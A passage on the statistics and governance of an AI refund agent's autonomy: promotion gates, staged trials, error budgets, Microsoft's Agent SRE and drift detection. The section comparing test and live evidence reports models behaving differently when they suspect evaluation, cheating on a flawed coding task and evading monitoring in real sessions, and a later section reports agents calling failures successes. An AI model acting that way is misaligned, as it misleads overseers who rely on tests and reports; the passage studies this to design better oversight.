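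The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that future requests will resemble the ones in the sample. Refund errors often come in runs, because an agent that misreads a rule will repeat the mistake. If all 149 audits came from one quiet week, the shop would learn little about how the agent performs in the week after a sale. The shop should spread its audits over the whole trial and include a busy period, even if it could reach the required count sooner.

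### A month without a breach

The statistical evidence for the second condition is much weaker than it seems. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. If the shop processes 12,000 refunds in a month without a breach, the bound is 0.025%, which still allows about three breaches in the next 12,000.

The shop would need to process about 432,000 refunds without a breach to show that breaches happen less than once a year. That would take three years, and by then the shop would have replaced the agent's model several times. If a single breach could send $40,000 to a stranger, three a month would cost $120,000, and no practical trial could rule out that loss. The shop therefore enforces its invariants outside the agent as well as counting breaches.

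A month without violations is even weaker evidence when clerks must approve every payment, because they may have rejected a forbidden payment before it reached the enforcement point. The test requests matter more here because each one shows whether the enforcement point stops a particular kind of violation, and the shop doesn't have to wait for the agent to attempt it.

### Checking until the agent passes

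After five errors in 500 audits, the shop is 23 audits short of the 523 it needs. If it audits 23 more decisions and passes the agent when they are all correct, the risk of wrongly promoting an agent can exceed 5%. The 5% figure applies to a single check at a sample size the shop chose beforehand, and every further check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by chance.

Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2%, exactly at the limit, and the shop audits 20 decisions a day. If the shop checks the gate once, after 600 audits, the agent has just under a 5% chance of passing. If the shop checks every evening and promotes the agent the first time it passes, the chance over the same 30 days is about 12%. Nearly a third of those passes would come on the eighth day, the first day an agent with no errors has enough audits (160) to pass. If the shop kept checking indefinitely, the agent would be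 certain to pass eventually.

A sequential test allows the shop to look as often as it likes. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. It compares two hypotheses as the evidence arrives. Here they are that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and that it is wrong 1% of the time. A simplified version for the shop works like this:

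1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each correct decision multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.0102.
3. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.02, which halves it.
4. The agent meets the first condition of the gate when the score reaches 20.

If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, its score stays the same on average, since 0.98 × 1.0102 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1. A worse agent's score shrinks on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't tend to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often someone checks it, so the risk of a false promotion is at most 5%. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the shop would give up on the agent and end the trial.

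The drawback is a larger sample. An agent with no errors needs 296 audits instead of 149, and each error requires another 68 correct decisions. An agent with five errors passes after 642 audits instead of 523. An agent that is right 99% of the time takes about 960 audits on average, or 48 days. One that is right 98.3% of the time has less than a one-in-four chance of ever passing.

The shop could also plan a few checks in advance and split the 5% among them. With four monthly checks at 1.25% each, it would promote the agent only if a fresh sample of 600 audits contained no more than four errors. This is easier to explain to the person who has to approve it, but a good agent may have to wait for the end of the month.

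Neither method accounts for a team that changes the agent after every failure and starts again. If the team tries ten versions, all at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The authorisation should therefore include the number of versions that failed before this one.

### Four stages of evidence

The audits can begin long before the agent pays anyone. A cautious organisation collects evidence in four stages, each riskier than the last and able to reveal problems that earlier stages can't.

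| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent decides stored requests that senior clerks have already settled | How customers would have answered the agent's questions, or how this month's requests differ |
| Shadow running | The agent decides live requests, but nobody uses its decisions | Whether payments go through correctly, or how customers react |
| Approval mode | The agent drafts each decision and a clerk approves it | What happens when no clerk is there to catch a mistake |
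| Small live share | The agent decides a random 5% of requests alone | Very rare failures, or fraud that begins once more people know about the agent |

Replay is quick and costs little, so the shop can run it on every new version. The shop can also replay each request several times to check that the agent makes the same decision each time.

OpenAI has tried the method on chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests a new model on past conversations from real use and uses its behaviour in them to predict how often it will misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, this prediction was more accurate than the previous model's rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the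 time in tests with GPT-5 models.

However, stored cases go out of date. OpenAI also tried the method on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and warned that older public conversations may not produce the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private ones. A shop that replays last year's requests has the same problem if it has since changed its products or return policy.

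OpenAI advises that a test should match real use in both the mix of tasks and how long they run. A refund agent that handles single requests correctly may still lose track of a dispute that goes on for 15 messages.

Shadow running solves the problem of old requests. It also keeps the clerks' judgements independent, because they decide each case without seeing the agent's draft. But they have to work every case from the beginning, which takes longer than checking a draft. The comparison also doesn't work for cases that need a conversation, because if the agent needs to ask for a photograph before deciding, nobody sends it one.

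Approval mode, which the shop uses now, tests the whole process, including the payment. Its weakness is that an inattentive clerk may miss mistakes, so the shop relies on random audits and planted errors. The mistakes that clerks catch also never reach customers, so the shop can't learn from complaints how serious they would have been.

Only the last stage shows what happens without a clerk. The 5% has to be a random sample of requests, since easy requests alone would prove little about the rest. At 20 requests a day and its baseline error rate, the agent would make about ten mistakes in a month. If all ten were unjustified payments of $50, they would cost $500.

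Because so little is at stake, the shop can start this stage on weaker evidence. In one planned check after 500 audits, it tests whether the agent's accuracy is above 97%, the level below which having clerks check every draft would pay for itself. Five errors in 500 put the error rate below about 2.1%, so the agent may start on the live share even though it hasn't passed the 98% gate. It must still meet the other three conditions in full before the first payment.

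Auditors then examine all 20 live decisions each day, and the results still count towards the sequential score. If the next 142 decisions are all correct, the score reaches 20 on day 33 of the trial, and the head of customer service can consider widening autonomy to the whole class.

### Two published gates

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give one of the most explicit rules for promotion. Their framework is for agents that learn a particular professional's way of working, and it sets autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first observes, then produces drafts in isolation (L0), then proposes outputs for approval (L1), and finally acts alone under monitoring (L2). Leaving the observation stage takes only a person's authorisation. After that, the agent moves up from one tier to the next under this rule:

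graduate ⇔ C1 and C2 and (no scorer or Q1) and H_auth = 1

The conditions use a correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a window of N consecutive outputs.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C1: ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago) | The agent needs fewer corrections than before |
| C2: ρ(now) ≤ τ_corr | The correction rate is below a fixed limit |
| Q1 | A large enough share of outputs reaches a minimum quality score, if the organisation has a validated way to score them |
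| H_auth = 1 | A person has explicitly authorised the promotion |

Promoting the agent requires both evidence and a person's approval, while demotion is automatic. This is sensible because a wrongful demotion takes up some of the clerks' time, whereas a wrongful promotion can cost customers money.

The improvement condition, C1, is less convincing. If an agent needed no corrections three windows ago, its correction rate can't have fallen since, so the best agents fail C1 if it is read literally. An agent that hasn't improved will also often pass. Suppose the shop's clerks correct an average of two drafts a day, and the window is one day's 400 drafts. Even if the agent's quality never changes, its correction rate will be lower than it was three days earlier about 40% of the time.

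C2 applies its limit to the observed rate without adjusting for sample size, and the paper leaves the user to choose both the window size N and the limit τ_corr. If an organisation chose a window of 50 and a limit of 2%, an agent that was wrong 5% of the time would satisfy C2 in more than a quarter of its windows, even if reviewers caught every error. An organisation that adopts the rule should add a confidence bound and decide how often it will check. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may come from an inattentive reviewer, and they recommend testing reviewers periodically with planted errors.

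No agent in Weber and Taneja's pilot gained or lost autonomy under the rule, so the pilot did not test promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing the outputs and another grading them from 0 to 1. Teaching the system the professional's method raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell to 0.930 when requests moved to a new topic, and a different way of combining candidate answers brought it back to 0.957. These results suggest that a system can detect and repair a loss of quality, but Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

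*Soei*, by Khan and Kumar K S, instead specifies what kind of evidence each level of a coding agent's autonomy requires.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files | A record that separates edits that succeeded from edits the agent only requested |
| L2 | Hand back finished work without approval at each step | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, and no leaked credentials |
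| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Exact file versions traced through every hand-off, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Signed records of where each file came from, results checked against known answers, and automatic loss of autonomy if they get worse |

More than half of the completion claims in the study's sessions were made without verification, so the sessions fell far short of the proposed 95%. An estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without a check after the last edit. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams' figures could be very different.

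The prototype can't yet support the higher levels, as its designers acknowledge. It detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The software that decides what counts as a check also hasn't been tested enough. Khan and Kumar K S want it to be at least 95% precise before a gate relies on it. In their audit, 29 of the 30 episodes it had labelled "verified" were labelled correctly (96.7%), but a sample that small is compatible with a true precision of about 85%.

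Soei's gates would work well alongside Weber and Taneja's rule. The rule sets when a promotion may happen, and the gates ensure that the record behind it doesn't rely only on what the agent reports. Neither sets a minimum number of cases.

### Evidence from tests and evidence from live work

This evidence supports giving the agent more autonomy only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

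A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's audits use tools that read a model's internal state to try to score how far awareness of being tested shaped an actual choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 crossed the scoring threshold, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a test result for the effect.

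Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. If the same is true of the shop's agent, it would probably behave worse in use than it did in its trial.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct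 or false. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

The two findings are hard to compare because they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. Together they mean the shop can't correct test results by subtracting a fixed amount. A refund agent that treated its trial as a fraud test might refuse honest customers, while one that treated it as a customer service test might refund everybody.

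Good behaviour in recognisable tests may also fail to carry over to less obvious ones. In peralice's tentative experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments with planted shortcuts, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

Supervised live work avoids much of this problem because the requests are real. The shop can also hide the agent's autonomy level from the agent. In every mode after replay, the agent submits the same form to the enforcement point, which either pays or sends the draft to a clerk. If the agent's instructions and tools don't reveal which will happen, it can't behave differently when a clerk will review the draft. Replay shares part of this advantage. In OpenAI's study, models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release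 by Simulating Deployment* contrasts with traditional evaluations.

Live work also produces failures that test designers didn't foresee. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

For these reasons, the shop bases its gate on audited live decisions and uses replay only to reject bad versions early. But live evidence arrives slowly, at 20 audits a day, and covers only what customers happened to ask during the trial. An agent can also suspect that it is being tested during real work. Someone also has to look for misconduct. Zhang found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2% of real coding sessions, but only by searching the transcripts for them.

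The trial also can't show how promoting the agent will change customers' behavior. While the agent decides 5% of requests, a customer with a false story has a 95% chance of reaching a process that includes a clerk, so customers gain little by learning which false stories the agent accepts. Once the agent decides every request, anyone who finds such a story can use it every time.

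## Adjusting autonomy as the error budget is spent

Suppose the refund agent passes its gate and starts paying refunds of up to $50 alone. Its authority is based on evidence from the trial, which becomes less relevant as customers, products and policies change. The shop could wait for the next scheduled review to adjust the agent's authority, or it could raise and lower that authority according to how much of the error budget is left.

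### The rule and the evidence for it

Telukunta and colleagues state this rule in two equations:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)), where g is non-decreasing

N is the number of decisions in the period, B is the error budget and a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time *t*. Telukunta and colleagues want an organisation to give the agent more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, move back towards human review as the budget runs down, and stop increasing autonomy altogether once the budget is spent.

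Requiring g to be non-decreasing is a weak constraint. A function that gives the agent the same autonomy at every balance satisfies it, and so does one that withdraws all autonomy after the first error. The rule's effect therefore depends on which g the organisation chooses.

The framework sorts controls into four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, the people who supervise them, and the operation of the whole fleet. The rule that ties autonomy to the error budget belongs to the fleet layer. The framework's three studies support the layers but not this rule.

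| What the study examined | What it found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 62 failures of AI agents | 51 involved weaknesses in more than one layer | Whether budget-linked autonomy would have prevented any of them |
| 22 tools for running agents | 9 had detailed documentation of a fleet control | How many can link autonomy to a budget, since any one of ten kinds of fleet control was enough |
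| 35 company deployments | All were at the lowest of five maturity levels | Whether agents under the rule make fewer or milder errors |

Public incident records are a poor test of an error budget. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that these records contain too many spectacular failures and too few silent ones, and a budget is mainly useful for noticing small errors as they accumulate. Their maturity scale requires budget-linked autonomy only at the highest level, so the deployments they studied provide no evidence of how it works in practice. A direct test would compare the errors that reach customers from similar agents with fixed and budget-linked autonomy.

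### A schedule for 240 errors

The shop chooses four steps. Its auditors check one decision in 20, so each mistake they find represents about 20 wrong decisions.

| Budget left | Mistakes found in 30 days of audits | What the agent may do | When it gets there at a burn rate of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half (over 120 errors) | 5 or fewer | Pay refunds up to $50 alone; the shop may consider widening this | At the start |
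| Half to a fifth (120 to 48) | 6 to 9 | Pay refunds up to $50 alone, with no widening | Day 10 |
| Less than a fifth (under 48) | 10 or 11 | Pay refunds up to $20 alone; a clerk approves larger ones | Day 16 |
| None | 12 or more | Draft decisions for a clerk to approve | Day 20 |

At a burn rate of 1.5, the agent makes 12 wrong decisions a day instead of the 8 its objective allows. If it starts with a full budget, half is gone on day 10, four-fifths on day 16 and all of it on day 20. The agent will make another 120 errors by day 30, but clerks will see those drafts before any customer does.

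The days in the table are averages. After 20 days and 400 audits, there is nearly an even chance that the auditors have found fewer than 12 mistakes and the agent is still paying some refunds alone. The schedule can also penalise a good agent. If an agent is right 99% of the time, auditors will still find ten or more mistakes in 600 audits about 8% of the time. The shop can accept this because the extra checks take only some of the clerks' time.

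### Regaining authority

The shop also has to decide how the budget refills. If it started a new budget every 30 days, the agent in the example would regain full authority on day 31 without having improved. It would then go through the same cycle every month.

The shop therefore counts errors from the past 30 days. The agent regains error budget only when it makes fewer new errors than the number that drop out of the count.

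This rolling total makes the schedule stricter than the objective. At its baseline accuracy of 98.3%, the agent would make about 204 errors in any 30 days, leaving 36 in its budget. It would meet its 98% objective but still need approval every day for refunds over $20. It would have to be right at least 98.4% of the time to keep full authority, and over 99% of the time to be considered for more. The stricter schedule is defensible because an agent that barely meets its target has no room for a bad week, but the shop should understand this effect before choosing it.

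A rolling total can also make the agent repeatedly lose and regain authority. Suppose the auditors have found nine mistakes in the past 30 days, which leaves an estimated 60 errors in the budget. A tenth mistake reduces that to 40, below the threshold of 48, and the agent loses authority over refunds above $20. The next morning the oldest mistake drops out of the 30-day window, the estimate returns to 60 and the agent gets its authority back. An agent near the threshold could change level several times a week while its work stayed the same, and the clerks would not know which refunds to expect.

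The remedy is to require a higher balance for restoring authority than for removing it:

| Restriction | Starts when the balance is | Ends when the balance is |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for refunds over $20 | Below 48 errors | Above 96 errors |
| Drafts only | Zero | Above 48 errors |

After the tenth mistake, the agent now has to wait until the audits of the past 30 days contain no more than seven mistakes, whereas before it only had to wait for one to drop out of that period.

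Release freezes often use a single threshold. Real Python's *error budget* describes a widely copied version of Google's policy that lifts the freeze as soon as the budget's balance is positive. This rule suits a team that releases software once a week better than an agent that makes 400 decisions a day.

### Microsoft's Agent SRE

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents seven open-source packages for controlling agents. One of them, Agent SRE, manages objectives and error budgets. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for this package, defines eight indicators and gives each a default target.

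| Indicator | Default target | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 99.5% | 30 days |
| Tool calls that select the right tool | 99.9% | 7 days |
| Response time, 95th percentile | 5 seconds | 1 hour |
| Average cost per task | $0.50 | 24 hours |
| Compliance with policy | 100% | 24 hours |
| Length of a chain of agents delegating to one another | At most 3 | 24 hours |
| Hallucination rate, as graded by an LLM judge | At most 5% | 24 hours |
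| Gap between stated confidence and success rate | At most 0.05 | 30 days |

The default for task success would allow the refund agent 60 wrong decisions a month instead of 240. *Agent SRE*, Microsoft's download page for the package, gives a hallucination rate below 1% as an example, so Microsoft's suggestions differ.

Agent SRE assigns each objective one of five health states. An objective is *healthy* while it is within budget, *warning* when the burn rate reaches 2, *critical* when the burn rate reaches 10, *exhausted* when no budget remains, and *unknown* when there isn't enough data.

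When the budget runs out, the software sends an alert by default. It can also halt new deployments, slow the agent down or open a circuit breaker, which blocks all calls to the agent until a person resets it. None of these actions makes part of the agent's work require approval again, so the shop would have to build its schedule separately.

#### Errors in the draft's arithmetic

The shop could not base its schedule on the draft's formulas as they stood in June 2026. Microsoft calculates the burn rate as follows:

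burn rate = (errors ÷ events) ÷ (budget ÷ period in seconds)

Burn rate is usually defined as the error rate divided by the error budget. In Microsoft's example, an agent with a 0.5% budget makes five errors in 100 events, so its burn rate by the usual definition is 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10. Microsoft first divides the budget by the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days and gets a burn rate of about 26 million. If the refund agent made one wrong decision in a day's 400, its burn rate would be 0.125 by the usual definition. By Microsoft's it would be 324,000, and that one error would put the objective in the critical state.

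The draft also adds 1 to the total for each failure but stores the budget as a fraction. The refund agent would therefore exhaust its budget of 0.02 on its first error instead of its 240th. The draft forbids developers from subtracting old errors when their records are discarded, so the balance would not recover as errors aged. Entering the budget as 240 would correct the count, but it would give an agent exactly on target a burn rate of 216.

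A budget of zero causes a different problem. The draft treats a budget as exhausted when failures equal or exceed it, so a budget of zero is exhausted with no failures at all. The default target for policy compliance is 100%, so an objective based only on that indicator would have exhausted its budget before the agent had done anything. If the shop had chosen the circuit breaker as its response, the breaker could lock out an agent that had never made a mistake. For rules that allow no failures, the toolkit has a separate package, Agent OS, that checks actions before they run.

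Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the package, contradicts the draft. The tutorial's sample output shows five failures against a budget of 0.005 but lists the budget as not exhausted. Its code also records a success whenever a task finishes without a software error, so a refund paid to a customer who wasn't owed one would count as a success. The shop could avoid this by supplying its auditors' verdicts instead.

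The download page describes a public preview that also lets a new version of an agent take over gradually while budget remains. In the page's example, the new version handles 5% of the work for two hours and 25% for another four before taking over completely. The refund agent would decide about 18 requests in those six hours, far too few to show that the new version meets a 98% objective.

### Weighting errors by severity

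Agent SRE and the shop's schedule both record each event as good or bad, so a trivial mistake uses as much of the error budget as a serious one.

The shop could instead give each error a number of points: half a point for an amount that is slightly wrong, one for an undeserved payment and two for a wrong refusal. It keeps the budget at 240 points. Suppose the agent makes 150 errors in 30 days:

| Error | Number | Points each | Total |
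|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong amount | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Undeserved payment | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Wrong refusal | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| All errors | 150 | | 195 |

The agent has 90 errors left in its budget if each error counts equally, so it keeps its full authority. If the budget is measured in points instead, the agent has 45 points left and needs approval for refunds over $20.

The team that wants more autonomy has a reason to argue for low point values. Lowering a wrong refusal from two points to one, for example, would raise the balance from 45 to 105. *Beyond Code Generation* considers similar weights for its measure of finished code changes, but advises caution and warns against a single opaque score. The shop should set the points before it sees the month's results and report the unweighted count alongside the weighted one.

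Very large weights don't work with random audits. If one disastrous error counted for 240 points and an audit found it, the usual multiplication by 20 would turn it into 4,800 points. Invariants are meant to prevent errors that severe, so modest weights for ordinary mistakes are enough.

### Spending the budget and changing what it measures

An error budget can encourage a team to use it up. With 150 errors left, a team might try riskier instructions for the agent. Software teams are supposed to use their budgets this way because their users get new features in return, but a customer who wrongly loses a refund gets no such benefit.

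With a rolling total, unused errors don't expire at the end of the month, so the team isn't tempted to use them up before then. The shop can also require the team to try new instructions on stored requests first, then on a small share of live requests. A large balance of unused errors would let the team apply for wider authority for the agent, but the agent would still have to pass the promotion gate.

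Another objection is that lowering autonomy can change which cases the shop measures. Suppose the agent decides 400 refund requests a day. It gets two wrong among the 200 for up to $20 and ten wrong among the 200 for larger amounts, so its overall error rate is 3%. If clerks start approving the larger refunds and the shop counts only the decisions the agent makes alone, the measured error rate would fall to 1%. The error budget would recover, and the agent would get its authority back without having improved.

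The shop prevents this by auditing the agent's original draft for all 400 requests, including those that go to a clerk. A wrong draft counts against the agent even if the clerk corrects it. The shop can separately track the errors that reach customers to see how much harm the restrictions prevent.

Auditing every kind of request doesn't fully remove the effect. People with false stories may stay away while clerks are checking, then return when the agent regains its authority. The shop can first restore the agent's authority over a small random share of requests, as it did in the trial.

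### Agents that fail together

Agents that share tools or memory can fail together while each stays within its own budget. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent that sorts technical problems mistakes a harmless login for a stolen account. It writes this conclusion to shared memory, where other agents read it and start locking accounts and isolating computers. Staff receive thousands of plausible tickets, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy.

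The framework expresses the risk of a group as:

group risk = sum of the agents' own risks + risks from interactions between them

Separate error budgets cover only the agents' own risks. To keep a problem from spreading, the framework recommends keeping *k*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, below 1. If *k* is constant and below 1, one original failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) failures, including itself. That is two failures when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

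Suppose the shop had ten agents like the refund agent, all relying on the same delivery records, and a fault in those records caused each agent to make 100 wrong decisions in one day. If each started with a full budget, it would still have 140 errors left and keep its full authority, although together the agents would have failed 1,000 customers.

Combining the budgets doesn't help much, because the ten agents would still have more than half left, 1,400 of their 2,400 allowed errors. The speed of the failures is a better warning. The agents' objectives together allow only 80 errors a day, and their combined burn rate of 12.5 is high enough to trigger an alert.

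An alert comes after the first customers have received wrong decisions. Telukunta and colleagues also suggest labelling each shared record with its source, giving it an expiry date and restricting who can write to it. Such controls may be hard to buy, since none of the 22 tools had full documented coverage of interactions between agents, which played a part in 27% of the incidents in the study.

### Limiting money, risk and attention together

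The error budget is only part of one of the three budgets that *Beyond Code Generation* would use together to limit a coding agent's autonomy:

| Budget | What uses it up | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Running the model, its tools and its tests | At most $0.50 per request |
| Risk | Likely harm, actions that are hard to undo, and use of the error budget | 240 wrong decisions in 30 days |
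| Human attention | Answering questions, reviewing, approving and handling incidents | The clerks' working hours |

Telukunta and colleagues count cost overruns against the same budget as wrong decisions, so an expensive month could reduce an accurate agent's autonomy. They treat human attention as a separate condition, which requires that supervisors and their tools can handle the full variety of what the agents do, even at the busiest time. Separate budgets for cost, wrong decisions and human attention make it easier to see whether the agent needs a cheaper model, better instructions or more supervisors.

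*Beyond Code Generation* also gives a formula for choosing between ways of carrying out a task. The organisation picks the plan with the highest score:

score = expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failures − ν × human attention

The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν. If the shop's plans with and without a clerk have the same value and running cost, the formula gives the shop's existing cost floor, under which a $1.50 check is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above 3%.

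Choosing plans by score alone could breach the objective. If overtime doubled the cost of a check to $3, the break-even error rate would rise to 6%. An agent that was wrong 5% of the time would then score better without a clerk's check, although the objective allows only 2%. To prevent this, the paper requires every plan to meet the organisation's objectives, policies and security rules, whatever its score. It presents the scheme as a proposal to be validated and reports no trial.

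The shop's schedule also has a practical problem, because each reduction in autonomy creates more work for the clerks. If half the requests are for more than $20, approving those takes ten hours of clerks' time a day. When the error budget runs out, all 400 drafts need approval, which takes 20 hours. By then the shop may have moved its clerks to other jobs.

If the clerks had only ten hours a day, they could check 200 drafts, and the backlog would grow by 200 a day. They could keep up by spending half as long on each draft, but they would miss more mistakes. The shop should arrange in advance for other trained staff to help, and decide how long customers can wait if nobody is free.

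## Detecting drift

The autonomy schedule responds to errors only after auditors find them, and it responds the same way whatever caused them. It would restrict even an unchanged agent if the auditors had become stricter. The shop therefore also has to watch for drift, a change in the agent, its inputs or its surroundings that makes past evidence about the agent unreliable.

### Where drift comes from

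| What changed | Signal that shows it | What it is easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of request | The mix of products, languages or reasons for a refund shifts | A busy week after a sale |
| The model or its instructions | Reference cases get different answers | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Tools or data | Fields go missing, or values no longer match other records | A brief outage |
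| The agent's accumulated memory | A copy with an empty memory does better on the same requests | Growing efficiency, since the agent looks up less |
| The grading criteria | Scores change on cases that people labelled long ago | A worse agent |
| The reviewers' care | Clerks catch fewer planted errors | A better agent, since corrections fall |

The last two rows concern the measurement, not the agent. If the share of mistakes that clerks catch falls from 30% to 15%, for example, their corrections will halve and the agent will seem to make half as many mistakes.

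An agent can also drift while staying within every limit. *Decision Intelligence Runtime* (Huk, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that refunds a slightly late parcel because the customer says a wedding is ruined, although the policy requires the parcel to be 48 hours late. The refund is small, so it passes every check. In another example, an agent with a 15% cap on discounts offers 14.9% to everyone who threatens to leave.

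A rolling average would reveal the discounts and show the refund agent's payments gradually rising towards $50. It wouldn't reveal the wedding refunds, because their size isn't unusual. Huk suggests training a narrow classifier to recognise such cases, since the same story might sway a general-purpose language model. A smaller team can have people read a random 5% to 10% of the agent's explanations. The shop already audits 5% of decisions, so its auditors only need to record when a story seems to have outweighed the policy.

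### Replay after an announced change

When the shop itself rewrites the agent's instructions or moves to a newer model, for example, the shop's audits of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Before relying on those audits again, the shop should replay its reference cases, a set of stored requests, on the new version.

A model that is better on average can still fail where its predecessor succeeded. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates across four families of open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence only partly explained which answers became wrong after the update, and it explained less on harder tasks. The shop therefore can't rely on replaying only the requests on which the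 old version had low confidence.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of replay that uses few resources and doesn't touch a live system. The new model receives the tool outputs recorded in the original case, and software compares its observations, inferences and verdict with the old ones. If the new model requests delivery data that the old one never requested, the recording can't supply it. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that records of the old version can support many other tests but can't show whether its replacement is worse, so the shop still has to run the new version.

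The paper on replay uses a batch of 50 cases as its example. If an update broke 3% of refund decisions, a batch that size would have a 22% chance of containing none of the broken ones. Suppose the shop uses 500 cases instead, of which the old version got 490 right. The new version breaks 15 of those and fixes five others, so accuracy falls from 98% to 96%. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

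The shop should also run the old version twice on the same cases. Some answers will change between those two runs, which shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

Even if the new version passes, the shop still needs fresh audits of live decisions.

### Changes that nobody announces

Most companies reach a language model through its provider's servers, and the provider can change what runs there without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve their models, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply.

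The team found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, an average of about one change per endpoint every 14 months. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

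This test would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts where the most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears.

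Both tests are sensitive enough to cause false alarms. New hardware can shift the probabilities without changing any refund decisions, so the shop should respond to an alarm by replaying its reference cases.

#### Tools and memory

Silent changes to tools cause particular trouble for agents that learn from experience. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a simple calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service and gave them a similar task. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used "attendees" before used it again, although the tool's description listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request but stored an event with no participants.

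With complete documentation available, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%, and reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. They looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each action helped more, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

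The refund agent could fail the same way. Suppose the order system's status code 3 used to mean "delivered" and now means "returned to sender". An agent that remembers the old meaning will refuse refunds to customers who never received their parcels. It will also be faster and cheaper because it no longer looks the code up, so a dashboard of speed and cost would show an improvement.

The shop can check for this kind of fault by giving the same requests to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. If the copy does better, the memory is probably the cause. Memory can make an agent worse even when no tool has changed. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that adding memories from new tasks made agents worse at old ones, even though the model and the old tasks stayed the same.

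It is hard to say how often to run such checks. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the median onset of detectable drift at 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation, so the shop shouldn't base a schedule on it.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If an LLM judge starts flagging more refunds, either the agent or the judge may have changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes the two by regularly running the current judge on an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Because the examples and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can widen or narrow the gap between its scores and the labels.

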